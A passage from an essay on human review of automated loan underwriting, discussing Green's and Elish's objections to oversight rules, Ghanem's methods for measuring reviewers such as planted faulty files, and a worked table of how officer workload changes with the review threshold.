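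Lenders also haven't settled whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors. Khoei's *When Models Fail* finds that American car lenders differ widely in how much of their underwriting they automate. Some may keep underwriters because they could help when conditions change suddenly, a benefit that wouldn't show up in average results from ordinary years.

### Objections from Green and Elish

Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes his view that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". In his view, such rules give governments cover to use faulty algorithms without fixing them. For example, an agency facing protests over a model that wrongly refuses benefits might have an official sign each refusal. The protests may then fade even though the same people are refused. A lender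 could have a similar motive to add a sign-off where applicants have extra legal rights against decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong, given the results with bird photographs and Lu's loan officers, but Green's remedy doesn't depend on that claim. He wanted institutions to take responsibility for oversight and to have evidence that human review works before they rely on it. That is reasonable, and a lender could do it. Pan, the software executive who wrote in The Business Times, says a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if it rarely changes a decision. That is fair, as long as the bank doesn't also count the checkpoint as protection against errors.

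The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person with little control over an automated system may take the blame when it fails. She called that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas this person protects the system by absorbing the blame. For example, if an officer with nine minutes for each file approves a loan based on forged accounts, the manager who set her workload can easily blame her because her name is on the approval. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning from Ranisch and colleagues that in medicine, patients as well as doctors could become scapegoats.

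Blaming a reviewer is fairer if she had the skill, information and time to find the error, and the authority to refuse. Ghanem argues that a reviewer who lacks the first three shouldn't count as oversight, and that a named person who sets the policy should answer for the outcome. If the lender also records how long each reviewer had for each file, it will be harder to shift the blame onto her.

### How to measure a reviewer

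Ghanem proposes several ways to check whether review works. The paper is an argument about software security and reports no new experiment, but most of the checks would suit a lender.

One option is to have the officer record her own decision before she sees the model's. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that such designs made people rely less on wrong advice. Recording a decision first takes longer. It also achieves little if the officer then quietly changes her answer to match the model's, so the lender should keep both answers. The officer can still read the model's reasons afterwards and look for contradictions, as Lu's officers did.

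The lender can also plant false files with a known fault, such as forged accounts. If it adds one to every 50 real files, a team that reads 40 files a day will see about 200 planted errors a year. That is enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about seven percentage points, for 2% more work. The team would see only about 50 real errors a year, and the lender might not learn of them until the loans went bad. Planting also makes errors five times as common, which may keep officers alert. If so, the measured catch rate would apply only while the planting continued.

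Officers might find planted errors more easily than real ones. Ghanem suggests dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the model's errors by her miss rate on independently planted errors. If officers miss 60% of the model's errors but only 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. This would suggest that the officers and the model tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both give too much weight to tidy accounts. The lender would then be far less protected than the results on planted errors suggested.

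Comparing the override rate with the model's known error rate is cheaper but slow. If the model is wrong on 0.5% of files and an officer catches half of its errors, she should make about one justified override in every 400 files. By the rule of three, she would have to review about 1,200 files without an override before the lender could reasonably suspect her of approving everything. At ten files a day, that takes nearly six months.

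A high override rate is easier to interpret. If an officer overrides 5% of the same files, at least nine in ten of her overrides must be wrong. An override rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove much because, as with the infusion pumps, it doesn't show which overrides were justified.

### How many files an officer can read

The lender in the earlier examples receives about 40 applications a day above its $100,000 threshold. If it has four officers who each spend six hours a day on reviews, each officer has ten files a day and 36 minutes per file. At the lender that Chen and colleagues studied, the meeting with the applicant alone usually took about 30 minutes. Its officers approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, roughly three per working day, though they also handled applications they refused. Ten files a day is therefore a heavy load.

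Now suppose the lender lowers the threshold to catch more errors but doesn't hire anyone. Assume that each 40% cut in the threshold doubles the number of files, and that the model is wrong on 0.5% of files whatever their size. Assume too that officers catch half of the errors when they have at least 30 minutes per file, and proportionally fewer when they have less.

| Review threshold | Files per day | Minutes per file | Catch rate | Errors caught per year | Caught on loans above $100,000 |
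|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 40 | 36 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| $60,000 | 80 | 18 | 30% | 30 | 15 |
| $36,000 | 160 | 9 | 15% | 30 | 7 or 8 |

With a $60,000 threshold, the officers catch five more errors a year in total but ten fewer on the largest loans. Lowering the threshold to $36,000 doesn't increase the total, because every extra file takes time from the others. The lender would need seven officers to give each file 30 minutes with the $60,000 threshold, and 14 with the $36,000 threshold.

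The catch rates in the table are assumptions, and real ones might fall more slowly. Chen's officers added less profit during the busiest hours and in the half-hour before dinner, but the effect was fairly small. Some days will also be busier than average. If 60 files arrive on one day at the $100,000 threshold, each gets 24 minutes unless the officers leave some for the next morning. The lender should therefore track the time spent on each file and let a queue form when necessary, even though some applicants will wait longer.

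Ghanem expects that when volume is high, checking a sample carefully will catch more errors than approving every case in a hurry. This is untested, and under the assumptions above both methods would catch about the same number. Officers who spent 30 minutes on each of 48 of the 160 files would also catch about 30 errors a year. But the lender could choose which 48 files they read. If it chose the largest, most of the errors they caught would be on loans above $100,000, and the review threshold would in effect return to about $87,000.
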